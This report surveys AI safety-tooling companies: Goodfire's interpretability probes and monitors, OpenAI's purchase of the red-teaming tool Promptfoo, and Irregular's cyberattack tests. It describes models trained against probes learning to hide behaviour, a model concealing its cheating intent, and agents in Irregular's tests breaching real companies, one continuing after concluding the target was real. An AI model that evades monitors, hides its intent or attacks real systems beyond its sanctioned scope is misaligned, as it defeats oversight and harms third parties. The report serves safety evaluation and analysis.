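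Large models add an engineering problem. Goodfire wanted to record the internal signals, or activations, of a trillion-parameter model as it read 3 billion tokens (pieces of text). At 100 tokens per second, that would take nearly a year. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale*, the work becomes practical at tens of thousands of tokens per second, and at 30,000 it would take about 28 hours. To reach such speeds, Goodfire had to modify the software that serves the model, because that software wasn't designed for recording activations. Few customers could do this themselves, so this ability is probably a more durable advantage than the autoencoders were.

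By February 2026 Goodfire was describing its platform as a "model design environment" and using it with selected partners. Silico, launched in April, is for a wider market. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* describes it as an AI agent that does machine-learning research for $1,000 a month. Ember's customers had to know what to do with a feature, whereas an agent can run the experiments for a team that has no interpretability researcher.

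### Monitoring a model in use

Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* says that the company's platform can also monitor models in daily use. A bank that rents a closed model can't use such a monitor because it has no access to the model's activations, but it could instead rent an open model, which anyone can download, from a hosting company. Baseten, for example, runs open models such as Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 for other businesses. Because the host has the model on its own computers, it could read the activations while the bank only sent messages.

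Suppose a monitor catches 90% of bad sessions and wrongly flags 8% of good ones. If 10 of 1,000 sessions are bad, it will flag nine of them and about 79 good ones, so most flags will be mistakes, as with Lakera's guardrail.

Checking those flags could cost far more than running the monitor. If an employee on $50 an hour took five minutes over each of the 88 flags, the review would cost about $370. The monitor makes more sense as a first filter. Suppose the monitor costs 3 cents a session and a language model that reads the whole transcript costs 15 cents. Having the language model read all 1,000 sessions would cost $150. Running the monitor on all of them and the language model on only the 88 flagged ones would cost about $43 and leave people fewer sessions to check. The language model would still not catch the bad session that the monitor missed, because it would read only flagged sessions.

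OpenAI already works this way with its own probes. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first look for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine the suspect model's reasoning and actions, and agents read the full transcript before deciding whether to involve a person. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through this system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew what had happened, so the replay probably overstates the system's performance. But in a live case in September, the system took less than 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet. A developer that can build such a system needs Goodfire only for things its own probes miss.

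### Investors, scientists and unpublished revenue

Goodfire has raised $207 million in about 18 months. After the seed round, Menlo Ventures led a $50 million Series A in April 2025. B Capital led a $150 million Series B in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the Series B investors bought 12% of the company. Wing Venture Capital, which later led Gray Swan's Series A, took part in both rounds.

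Anthropic also invested in the Series A, but put in only $1 million, a fiftieth of the round. According to IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report by The Information, this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another startup. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that this kind of interpretability was "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. The sum is too small to give Anthropic much control, but its backing would have helped Goodfire win over other investors, who could hardly judge the research themselves.

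Several of the best-known customers are scientists who hope their models of DNA or other biological data have learned something biologists don't know. Arc Institute, a research organisation, used Goodfire's tools on its DNA model Evo 2, and its co-founder Patrick Hsu says the tools helped extract new biological concepts. Mayo Clinic, the American hospital group, began working with Goodfire on genomics models in September 2025. Goodfire discloses that Mayo also has a financial interest in the technology, which makes it an unusual customer.

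The most specific result comes from Prima Mente, a healthcare startup with a model that looks for Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA from the blood. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) reports that the scientific literature had no data on whether length was useful for diagnosis. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a model. The analysis shows what the model relies on, but that pattern may be specific to the dataset. If one hospital stored its blood samples differently and also supplied most of the Alzheimer's patients, fragment length would predict the disease only in that dataset. Doctors would need to see that fragment length also predicts the disease in new patients.

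This work has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it uses the same methods as safety research. A company that learns to interpret a DNA model more reliably may also get better at interpreting a chatbot, so scientists may be paying for safety research even if they don't care about it. The danger is that biology pays well enough to draw Goodfire away from its founding purpose.

Goodfire's revenue is unknown, as its funding announcements don't include a figure. Dynatrace paid about 37 times revenue for Arize. Goodfire would have needed about $34 million in annual revenue to justify its February valuation at that multiple. That equals about 2,800 subscriptions to Silico, which didn't exist yet. Investors were almost certainly paying for the research team and for what interpretability might become.

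### Training with the monitor's readings

Goodfire's most disputed idea is "intentional design", the use of interpretability during training. Goodfire complains that developers feed a model data and watch its scores without knowing what it is learning. It wants developers to be able to see and change what the model learns. In its main demonstration, Goodfire built probes that detect hallucinations (claims a model makes up) and used their readings as part of the reward in training. It says this halved hallucinations.

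Critics object that training on a probe's readings can ruin the probe. Suppose a model makes up a claim in 200 of 1,000 answers and the probe catches 180 of them. After training, the probe flags only 90. The model may now be making up claims in 100 answers, with the probe still catching 90% of them. Or it may still be making up claims in 200, because training has changed its activations in a way that hides half of the claims the probe would have caught before. Training rewards both outcomes equally, and the developer can no longer use the probe to tell them apart.

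Research on a related technique provides some evidence for this concern. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave out the intention and kept cheating. That experiment involved written text, which may be easier to disguise than activations, but the same kind of training put pressure on the model.

Balsam and McGrath answered such objections in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Backpropagation, or "backprop", calculates how to change each number in a model so that the model scores better. If a developer blocks one change, training tends to reach the same score another way. Goodfire therefore wants to alter what gets rewarded, so that the behaviour the developer wants is also the easiest to learn. It also freezes its detectors so that training can't alter them. According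 to StationLM's *The Cognitive Revolution*, a machine-written summary of the interview, models trained this way hallucinated less without learning to evade detection.

A frozen probe gives stronger protection if it reads a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the answers of the model being trained. If the probe reads the model being trained directly, that model's activations can still shift so that the probe no longer reads them correctly. With the frozen copy, the model can influence the probe's reading only through the text it writes, which anyone can check.

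Hallucination is a favourable test for Goodfire because developers can check a model's answers against an encyclopedia to see whether the improvement is real. Nobody has an equivalent reference for whether a model is deceiving the people who train it. Goodfire's success with hallucinations is therefore weak evidence that its methods would work on deception, where safety researchers most want a reliable probe.

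A developer could train with one set of probes and keep another set, built from different examples, only for checking. This would help as long as engineers didn't check the second set after every run and keep adjusting until it showed no problems, which would amount to training on it too, but more slowly. Goodfire could also apply its methods to the training data to find what it would teach a model before training begins. The company published work on this in June 2026. It seems a safer use of the tools than rewarding a model for low probe readings, because it puts less pressure on the probes.

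### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026 Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata that questioned the reason for building autoencoders. Cammarata had helped develop the theory of superposition while at OpenAI. He argues that researchers had misread much of the evidence for it, and that most neurons have one main meaning if someone looks hard enough.

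Cammarata's best example is a neuron in an old image-recognition model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. For years, researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated things into one neuron. Cammarata went back to the pictures, spent a few seconds asking what they had in common, and decided that the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, but not to a snail's shell. He also describes neurons in language models whose responses spread to related text. One that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

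Cammarata then tried to measure how common such neurons are. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had explained only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Now, with help from modern AI tools, he estimates about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times. For Qwen3-32B, a newer open model, IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports his preliminary finding that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are unexplained. Those percentages count neuron "poles", the two directions in which a neuron can respond. For example, a neuron can respond in one direction to pointed shapes and in the other to round ones. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters but left the details for a companion paper.

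These numbers depend much more on what counts as one meaning than on chance, since a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of only about four percentage points. A strict judge might say that "iy" and "do it yourself" are two meanings, while Cammarata counts them as a single meaning that has spread. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praises the essay but points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The two figures come from different models and different methods.

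Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the example neurons still look to him as if they have more than one. He also worries that a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but form part of a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks. A model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, so a complete dictionary of neurons would still leave most of the work undone. Even if only 3% of the neurons were unexplained, a developer trying to rule out deception couldn't ignore those 30,000.

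Some of the most enthusiastic praise came from OpenAI, where an employee who posts as Roon wrote that people might remember the essay "as a major moment in scientific history". Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, was just as excited on the day, though in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* he warned that Cammarata "may well not be right". One observer Mowshowitz quotes noticed that most of the enthusiasts at OpenAI weren't interpretability researchers, while people who did that work, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine. The specialists' reaction deserves more weight. Cammarata has probably shown that neurons are easier to label than the field believed, which is useful, but a developer can't predict what a model will do from the labels.

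The essay is both an advertisement and a risk for Goodfire. If researchers can read neurons directly, a university team with an open model and a good AI assistant could do much of the work itself, and Goodfire would have less to sell.

### OpenAI's offer and the work that followed

OpenAI was already interested in Goodfire. In the summer of 2026, while its staff were trying to work out why its agents had broken into other systems, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times (The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*). Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. IT之家, citing The Information's unnamed sources, reports that an OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion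 or making some other commercial arrangement. The purchase price would have been over four times Goodfire's February valuation.

OpenAI and Goodfire never agreed on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly believed that the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold to several AI developers. Under OpenAI's ownership, it would have struggled to persuade Anthropic or Google to let it inspect their models. Still, staying independent was a bold decision for a company with no published revenue. At Arize's multiple, Goodfire would need about $135 million in annual revenue to be worth $5 billion. If seven developers supplied all of it, each would pay around $19 million a year for work that its own researchers also do.

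On 16 November OpenAI announced a smaller arrangement with Goodfire as part of its embedded assessments programme, which critics say gives outside experts far less access than Altman had promised. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, where they will use Goodfire's platform to monitor training runs, trace the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). Goodfire calls this work "model forensics". The researchers can read internal signals while a model is still learning, which no outside tester can do. They might notice, for instance, that a model has begun to detect when it is being tested, long before its behaviour in tests changes.

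Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) complains that Goodfire's terms are the vaguest of the four organisations in the programme, and that nobody has explained what "deep access" to OpenAI's models means. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. His description seems right, since the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A contractor can make a model safer, perhaps more effectively than an auditor could, but the public learns much less from a contractor's work than from an auditor's.

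The dispute over intentional design also applies to this agreement, because the same researchers are to monitor OpenAI's training runs for bad behaviour and help train it out. If they use the same probes for both jobs, a run that shows no problems at the end will be hard to interpret. Goodfire says it will publish what it learns as the work goes on. It should say which probes it kept out of training. It should also say whether OpenAI ever changed or stopped a run because of what the probes detected, since one documented case would be better evidence for the product than a $5 billion offer.

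## Promptfoo: an AI developer buys its testing tool

OpenAI bought Promptfoo, which makes free software for testing applications built on language models, a few months before it tried to buy Goodfire. Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo, an engineering executive from Smile Identity, founded Promptfoo in 2024. Webster had led the language-model team at the chat service Discord, where he noticed that existing security scanners suited an earlier kind of software, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

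### What a test file contains

A Promptfoo user writes a text file listing the prompts to try, the models to send them to, and test cases that fill in the blanks in each prompt. The file can also contain assertions, which are conditions that a reply must meet. For example, a bank might list two versions of its agent's instructions, three models, and 200 customer questions with known answers.

The software tries every combination, so

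calls = prompts × models × test cases

An example in Promptfoo's *Getting started* uses one prompt to give 15 riddles to three OpenAI models, which takes 45 calls. The bank's test would take 1,200. Promptfoo shows the replies side by side in a table. Engineers can keep the file with the application's code and rerun it after each change, so they find out before release if a new instruction has broken answers that used to be right.

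The simplest assertions check whether a reply contains a particular word. One riddle's answer is "echo", so even the reply "It can't be an echo" would pass. Another kind measures how close the reply is in meaning to a reference answer. This allows for different wording, but "the fee is $5" and "the fee is $50" would probably score as very similar. For anything subtler, the user describes a good answer in plain language and a second model judges the reply, as in Haize Labs' products.

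The judge is easy to misconfigure. Suppose a bank asks it to score answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and it gives 170 answers a 1 and 30 answers a 0.2. If the judge returns only scores and the bank hasn't set a minimum, Promptfoo passes any answer that scores above zero, so the pass rate is 100%. With a minimum of 0.8, it would be 85%. Promptfoo's *LLM Rubric* warns users about this mistake.

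Promptfoo also automates red teaming. It writes attacks to suit the application, and these cover more than 50 kinds of weakness, according to Cankurt's product review, *Promptfoo*. One method, Hydra, holds a conversation with the target and changes its approach based on the replies. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* date Hydra to November 2025.

### Free software and paid extras

The free version has all the evaluation features and works with every model that Promptfoo supports. It also includes 10,000 red-teaming probes a month, according to Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes*. A probe here is one request to the system under test, unlike the probes that read a model's activations. An attack that takes ten messages therefore uses ten probes, and a bank that tried 20 such attacks for each of 50 weaknesses would use the month's allowance in one scan.

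Promptfoo sets the limit because some attacks need a language model to write and grade them, which costs money. Enterprises can buy more probes, continuous monitoring, shared dashboards, control over what each employee can see, and technical support. They can also pay to run everything on their own computers. Sacra, which researches private companies, calls this an open-core business because the basic product is free and the company charges for additions. An engineer can start using the tool without asking anyone, and Promptfoo earns money if her employer later wants to manage it.

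In July 2025 Promptfoo raised an $18.4 million Series A led by Insight Partners and joined by Andreessen Horowitz, bringing its total funding to $23.4 million. The company claimed that more than 100,000 developers and nearly 30 Fortune 500 companies used its free tools, according to Arghire's *Promptfoo Raises $18.4 Million for AI Security Platform*.

Eight months later, Webster and D'Angelo claimed in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to have 350,000 developers, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. A quarter is 125 companies, over four times the earlier number. The Next Web still reported 30-plus when the sale was announced, so the founders may have started counting any company where a team had tried the tool. None of these figures shows how many users paid, but Promptfoo had 23 employees, which suggests the paid business was still small.

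### The sale to OpenAI

OpenAI announced the purchase on 9 March 2026, and Promptfoo confirmed on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI. The companies didn't disclose the price, and Promptfoo's earlier valuation is also uncertain. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* puts it at $86 million after the Series A, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* puts it at about $119 million, although both cite the PitchBook database.

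OpenAI wanted the technology for Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for enterprises to build and run agents. OpenAI (2026) planned to build red teaming into Frontier, with tests for prompt injection, data leaks and tool misuse, and records that customers could show their compliance departments. It also promised to keep developing the free version of Promptfoo. Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would continue to support models from a range of developers.

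So far OpenAI seems to have kept both promises. The software still has the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. The opening example in Promptfoo's *Configuration* compares an OpenAI model with one of Google's. In November 2026 Cankurt still listed both a free and a commercial version. If OpenAI lost interest, other programmers could carry on from the last free release, but they would have to replace the staff and the service that writes many of the attacks.

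The purchase has already led OpenAI to drop its own testing service, Evals. On 3 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it was winding Evals down and recommended Promptfoo instead. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers could edit their tests until 31 October, and the shutdown was scheduled for 30 November. That is far more notice than the six weeks WhyLabs gave its customers, but moving tests still takes work. OpenAI (2026) tells customers to recreate them by hand and to check any judge again before relying on it. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one customer was confused to find that a file of exported results didn't contain enough information to run the test again.

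Customers may still be better off, because a Promptfoo file belongs to them and they can take it elsewhere. Evals could also test other developers' models, as OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* explains, but the tests were kept on OpenAI's platform.

### Developers as buyers and investors

OpenAI had made a similar purchase in December 2025, when it agreed to buy Neptune, whose software tracks models during training and helps researchers understand how they change. This is useful for safety but at least as useful for making models more capable. OpenAI (2025) said the two companies had already been developing tools together.

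Anthropic, by contrast, hired the founders and much of the team of Humanloop, a London company whose software helped businesses write prompts and evaluate the results. Humanloop closed its product the same year, 2025. This was bad for customers, who lost both the tool and the people who understood it. Promptfoo's customers were better protected because its software was free to copy. A bank choosing a testing tool from a small company should therefore ask what it could still run if the company disappeared.

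Developers also invest in startups. Anthropic put a little money directly into Goodfire, but it does more through the $100 million Anthology Fund, which it launched with Menlo Ventures in 2024. Menlo supplies the money, and Anthropic offers the startups credits to use its models. In 2026 the fund took part in a $40 million round for RunSybil, whose AI agents look for security holes in companies' software.

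RunSybil mostly protects ordinary software from attackers, so its work has little to do with whether an AI model is safe. It does use AI models heavily, and Anthropic sells access to them. Menlo is also a large investor in Anthropic and gains if its startups choose Claude. Accepting such money is riskier for a startup that tests AI models, because OpenAI might hesitate to show an unreleased model to a company partly owned by Anthropic's backers, even if their stake were too small to give them any influence.

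### Tools that developers give away

Developers also compete with safety startups by giving similar products away. OpenAI's free moderation service checks text and images for categories such as violence and self-harm. The current version is omni-moderation, and OpenAI shut down the older text-only models in October 2025. The service did poorly in the guardrail tests described earlier. It also can't enforce a customer's own rules, such as a bank's ban on financial advice, because OpenAI chooses the categories.

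Classifiers that customers can download and run themselves avoid some of these limits. Meta has released several versions of Llama Guard, including Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies each message according to a policy the customer has written, so a bank could describe financial advice in its own words. The bank would still have to pay for computers to run the model and for someone to check for mistakes.

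Anthropic's Petri, also released in October 2025, is closer to what safety researchers care about. It uses one model to hold many simulated conversations with another, looking for behaviour such as deception, and a judge scores the transcripts. Few banks would pay for this test, so the market would probably not have produced it. Because Anthropic gives Petri away, any startup hoping to sell a basic version now has to compete with a free one.

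Developers can afford to give guardrails away because they earn their money from model use. Suppose a developer makes $400,000 a year in profit from each bank that adopts its model, and could sell a guardrail for $50,000. If it gives the guardrail to eight banks, it loses $400,000 in possible sales, but it recovers that amount if the free guardrail persuades one more bank to adopt the model. A startup that sells only guardrails has no other income to make up for the lost sales.

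### What a vendor can still charge for

Neutrality is the most obvious thing that a developer can't sell. A bank that uses models from three developers may want the same tests run on all of them by a vendor with no stake in any. But Promptfoo already runs the same tests on more than 60 providers' models for free. Vendors can charge for choosing the tests and interpreting the results, though they probably can't charge much for software that only connects to every model.

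Enterprises will also pay for the routine but necessary parts of Promptfoo's paid version, such as dashboards, permissions and support. But security vendors, which already have contracts with customers such as banks, also sell these, and OpenAI can offer them to anyone who builds agents in Frontier.

That leaves outside testing companies with assurance for regulators and insurers. An outside company can put its name to a test result and lose business if the result is wrong. AI developers can't easily copy this, however good their free tools become. But this market depends on regulators and insurers asking for outside assurance, and a bank's own engineers may be satisfied with a free tool.

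### Testing rivals, and testing the owner

TinyFish's *Who owns the trust layer*, a commentary in a company newsletter, argues that whoever owns the evaluation tools influences which failures people look for. On this view, OpenAI could put more effort into tests on which its own models do well, or be slow to fix a problem affecting a rival's, without falsifying anything.

If a user has connected an OpenAI account, Promptfoo uses GPT-5 to judge the replies unless the user picks another model. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly passed an extra 3% of OpenAI's answers. If an OpenAI model and a competitor's were each right 90% of the time, they would then score 93% and 90%. On 200 questions, that is a difference of six answers, which could easily be luck, so a bank comparing the models would have no reason to suspect the judge.

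There is no evidence that OpenAI has arranged this, though. An earlier version of Promptfoo already used GPT-4 as its default judge, which suggests that the preference for OpenAI's models is older than the sale. A user with only an Anthropic account gets Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, a newer model than GPT-5. Because the method is open, a bank or any other user that doesn't fully trust OpenAI can change one line of the file, run the test again with another developer's judge, and read the answers on which the two judges disagree.

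Promptfoo's red-teaming service requires more trust from users than its ordinary evaluations do, because Promptfoo supplies some of the models that write and grade the attacks. Promptfoo lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as users. Anthropic can run ordinary evaluations on its own computers, but it would want a tester that OpenAI doesn't own, such as Gray Swan, to attack an unreleased Claude model.

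Testing the owner's own products is a harder problem. OpenAI has a strong reason to find flaws in Frontier, since a bank whose agent leaked account details might leave, but it has much less reason to publish them. If Promptfoo's staff found that agents on Frontier leaked data twice as often as agents on a rival platform, they would report it to their employer, OpenAI, which would decide who else to tell. In other areas, OpenAI doesn't treat its own testing as sufficient. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the outside experts who assess its models, including disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Promptfoo's staff couldn't meet that standard.

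The best argument for the sale is that built-in tests reach people who would never have looked for a testing tool. As an invented example, suppose 10% of companies building agents use a separate tool that finds 80% of the flaws, while 90% would run a weaker test already on their platform that finds half. If the companies' agents have similar numbers of flaws, the separate tool finds 8% of all flaws and the built-in test finds 45%. Busy engineers do tend to use the tools they already have. The argument is a good one for leaks and wrong answers, which both OpenAI and its customers want to prevent. But built-in tests do little to help a bank decide whether to use Frontier, or to help the public judge how safe OpenAI's models are.

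## Irregular: commercial tests that reached real companies

Irregular, an Israeli company, measures how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. It has its customers' models attack targets that are supposed to be simulated, whereas Gray Swan attacks the models themselves. In 2026, however, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real companies' systems during Irregular's tests.

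Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. It was first called Pattern Labs, and OpenAI listed it under that name among its outside testers. On 17 September 2025, Irregular (2025) announced $80 million in funding led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and said its annual revenue was in the "millions". The funding combines a seed round and a Series A, according to the company's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Irregular* that the team works inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which it expects will help the team see new threats early.

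### How a test works and what it decides

Irregular builds a network for an invented company and gives the model a goal within it. In one common format, capture the flag, the model must find a piece of secret information hidden on another machine. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a harder test, in which the model helps a dishonest employee get data he isn't allowed to see. The model must learn what systems the company has, reach the data, copy it and avoid detection. A model that can do each step separately may still fail to combine them, and a set of short exercises wouldn't reveal that.

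Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more on the new model and at least one other for comparison. The developer often switches off the released product's filters to learn what someone who got past them could do. If, for example, the older model completes a whole simulated attack in 2% of runs and the new one in 15%, the developer has reason to doubt that its old safeguards are still enough. It might add stronger filters or offer the model's cyber abilities only to approved customers.

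Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver results. OpenAI gave outside assessors several weeks to review its own tests of the gpt-oss models, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Three days leaves little time to check what the models did. If 5,000 runs took 300 turns each, a person reading one turn every ten seconds would need about two years of full-time work to read them all.

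### Who disclosed what

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face from one of its tests. Anthropic started searching its records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude entered real systems at three organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have reached the internet. All six involved Irregular's test environment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular.

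In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched a name Irregular had invented. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. An unreleased research model gained access to the third organisation's systems.

Anthropic told Irregular about the issue on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) then reported that one of its models had broken into a real website with the same name as an invented target. On 5 August, Meta said that its model had hacked another company and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same" issue Anthropic had disclosed (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company*).

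On 18 September, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. It too had known since late July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked.

| Developer | Earliest known incident | How it learned | Public disclosure | Outside organisations entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April | Its own review, 24 July | 30 July | Three |
| OpenAI | No date given | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One |
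| Meta | No date given | From Irregular, late July | 5 August | One |
| Google | May | From Irregular, late July | 18 September | Three |

Google argued that it didn't need to disclose the breaches because the model did no harm, according to Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its security, but the three companies hadn't invited anyone to look for flaws.

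People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) treats them mainly as a failure of supplier management, because the models had been told the attacks were part of an exercise. Jack Cable, head of the AI security startup Corridor, objected that models were still going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks.

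Anthropic's records give both of them some support. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually concluded in its written reasoning that the target was real, but it continued the attack. Mythos 5 considered that the target might be real but dismissed the idea. The research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. Google says Gemini also stopped, but hasn't named the version. Safety researchers badly want to know whether a model will stop in this situation, which a planned test can only imitate. But Anthropic acknowledges that six runs of three models are too few to show that newer models behave better.

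### Irregular's account

Irregular published its explanation on 14 August. Its engineers had not noticed that the invented name belonged to a little-known website, and the test machines had internet access by mistake. The models' instructions gave the addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all runs stayed within those addresses. Irregular counted incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

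If one run in 10,000 caused an incident, the chance of at least one incident would be 39% in 5,000 runs and 99% in 50,000. Irregular's true rate is lower, and incidents probably cluster in a few badly designed tests, but a company that runs this many simulations should still expect rare failures.

Parts of the account are hard to accept. Irregular traced the problem to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different one. The internet connection could explain all three, but the unlucky name explains only the first. Irregular also said that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment publicly. Readers would have assumed that every affected developer had come forward, but Google did so only five weeks later. A week before Irregular's statement, Martin (2026) had reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there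 were more* that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected. Its contracts may have required it to stay silent. If so, the public could learn about a tester's mistake only when the tester's customers chose to reveal it.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that outsiders couldn't verify anything in Irregular's post. The company gave no total number of incidents and no dates for its fixes.

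In November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He also said Irregular had solved the problem on the day it happened. He presumably meant the day Irregular found out, because models had been reaching real systems since April. The time pressure comes at least partly from customers who want results within three days, so better engineering at Irregular may not be enough unless developers allow more time.

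### Changes to the tests and contracts

Irregular disabled the faulty test and searched its logs. It also promised to have people review more of what models do, agree on each test's setup with the customer in writing, and recheck invented names before each run. According to an unnamed source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way of containing them.

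Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models offline was among the "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, was more sympathetic and suggested that testers need new best practices. Real attackers use the internet, so an offline test may miss dangerous capabilities, and the developer could then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. Lahav and the UK's AI Security Institute argue that some tests need controlled internet access.

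None of the four developers appears to have dropped Irregular. OpenAI said it would continue the partnership while reviewing how it agrees on internet access, monitoring, when to stop a test, and how quickly a tester must report an incident. Anthropic promised more rigorous checks on its vendors. Neither company has published new contract terms. The developers may have stayed because they trust Irregular, but few companies can do this work, and a developer that left would have to find another tester before its next release.

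### Who owes the victims

A company that a model attacked during a test has no contract with the tester or the developer, and it could sue both. The two may have agreed that one will cover the other's losses, but that agreement can't reduce what they owe the company, which didn't sign it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by victims. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes a plausible case for recklessness when a company disables a capable model's safeguards and leaves it connected to outside networks. This fits the Hugging Face attack better than Irregular's tests, because OpenAI knew that its test environment had a limited link to the outside, while Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were online.

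The recklessness provision also requires intentional access, and no court has decided whose intent counts when a model breaks in by itself. In the closest precedent Cohen and colleagues cite, an appeals court in 1991 upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program caused damage without further direction from him, but he had released the program on purpose.

Negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, looks like a better claim. Anthropic has acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection and watched the logs more closely. That acknowledgment would help a plaintiff suing either company. In California, a law in force since January 2026 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it acted autonomously. ImmuniWeb's *Irregular won't reveal if more AI labs were hit* notes that the law does not settle which company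 in the chain has to pay.

Proof would still be difficult, because Irregular and the developers hold the transcripts. In a law review article, Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model does something that closely resembles a deliberate crime, a jury should be able to hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan also argues for a wider duty of care where the loss is economic, the most likely kind here. Courts haven't yet had to apply either idea to Irregular's tests.

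Models from more than one developer attacked the company with the unlucky name. If it spent $300,000 on repairs, it might struggle to show how much of the damage Claude caused and how much a rival's model did. Irregular ran all of those tests, so it would be the obvious defendant, but the developers have far more money. No lawsuit against Irregular appears to be public, perhaps partly because the losses were small. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

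### One supplier for four developers

When several developers share a tester, its errors affect all of them at once. Suppose any tester has a 5% chance of making a serious configuration error in a year. If four developers use separate testers, the chance that errors affect all four that year is about six in a million. If they share one tester, the chance is 5%. Sharing therefore makes an industry-wide failure far more likely, although the average number of developers affected is 0.2 a year in both cases.

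Sharing a tester also helped end the problem, because the other developers heard about it within days of Anthropic telling Irregular. With separate testers, each developer would have had to find its own error, and Anthropic took about three months to find this one even with the transcripts.

An error in the results could be more dangerous than an error in containment. If an Irregular test underestimated models' abilities, several developers might release models with inadequate safeguards, and comparing results with one another wouldn't reveal the mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by having a second tester measure the same ability with different scenarios.

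### Other testers in the same months

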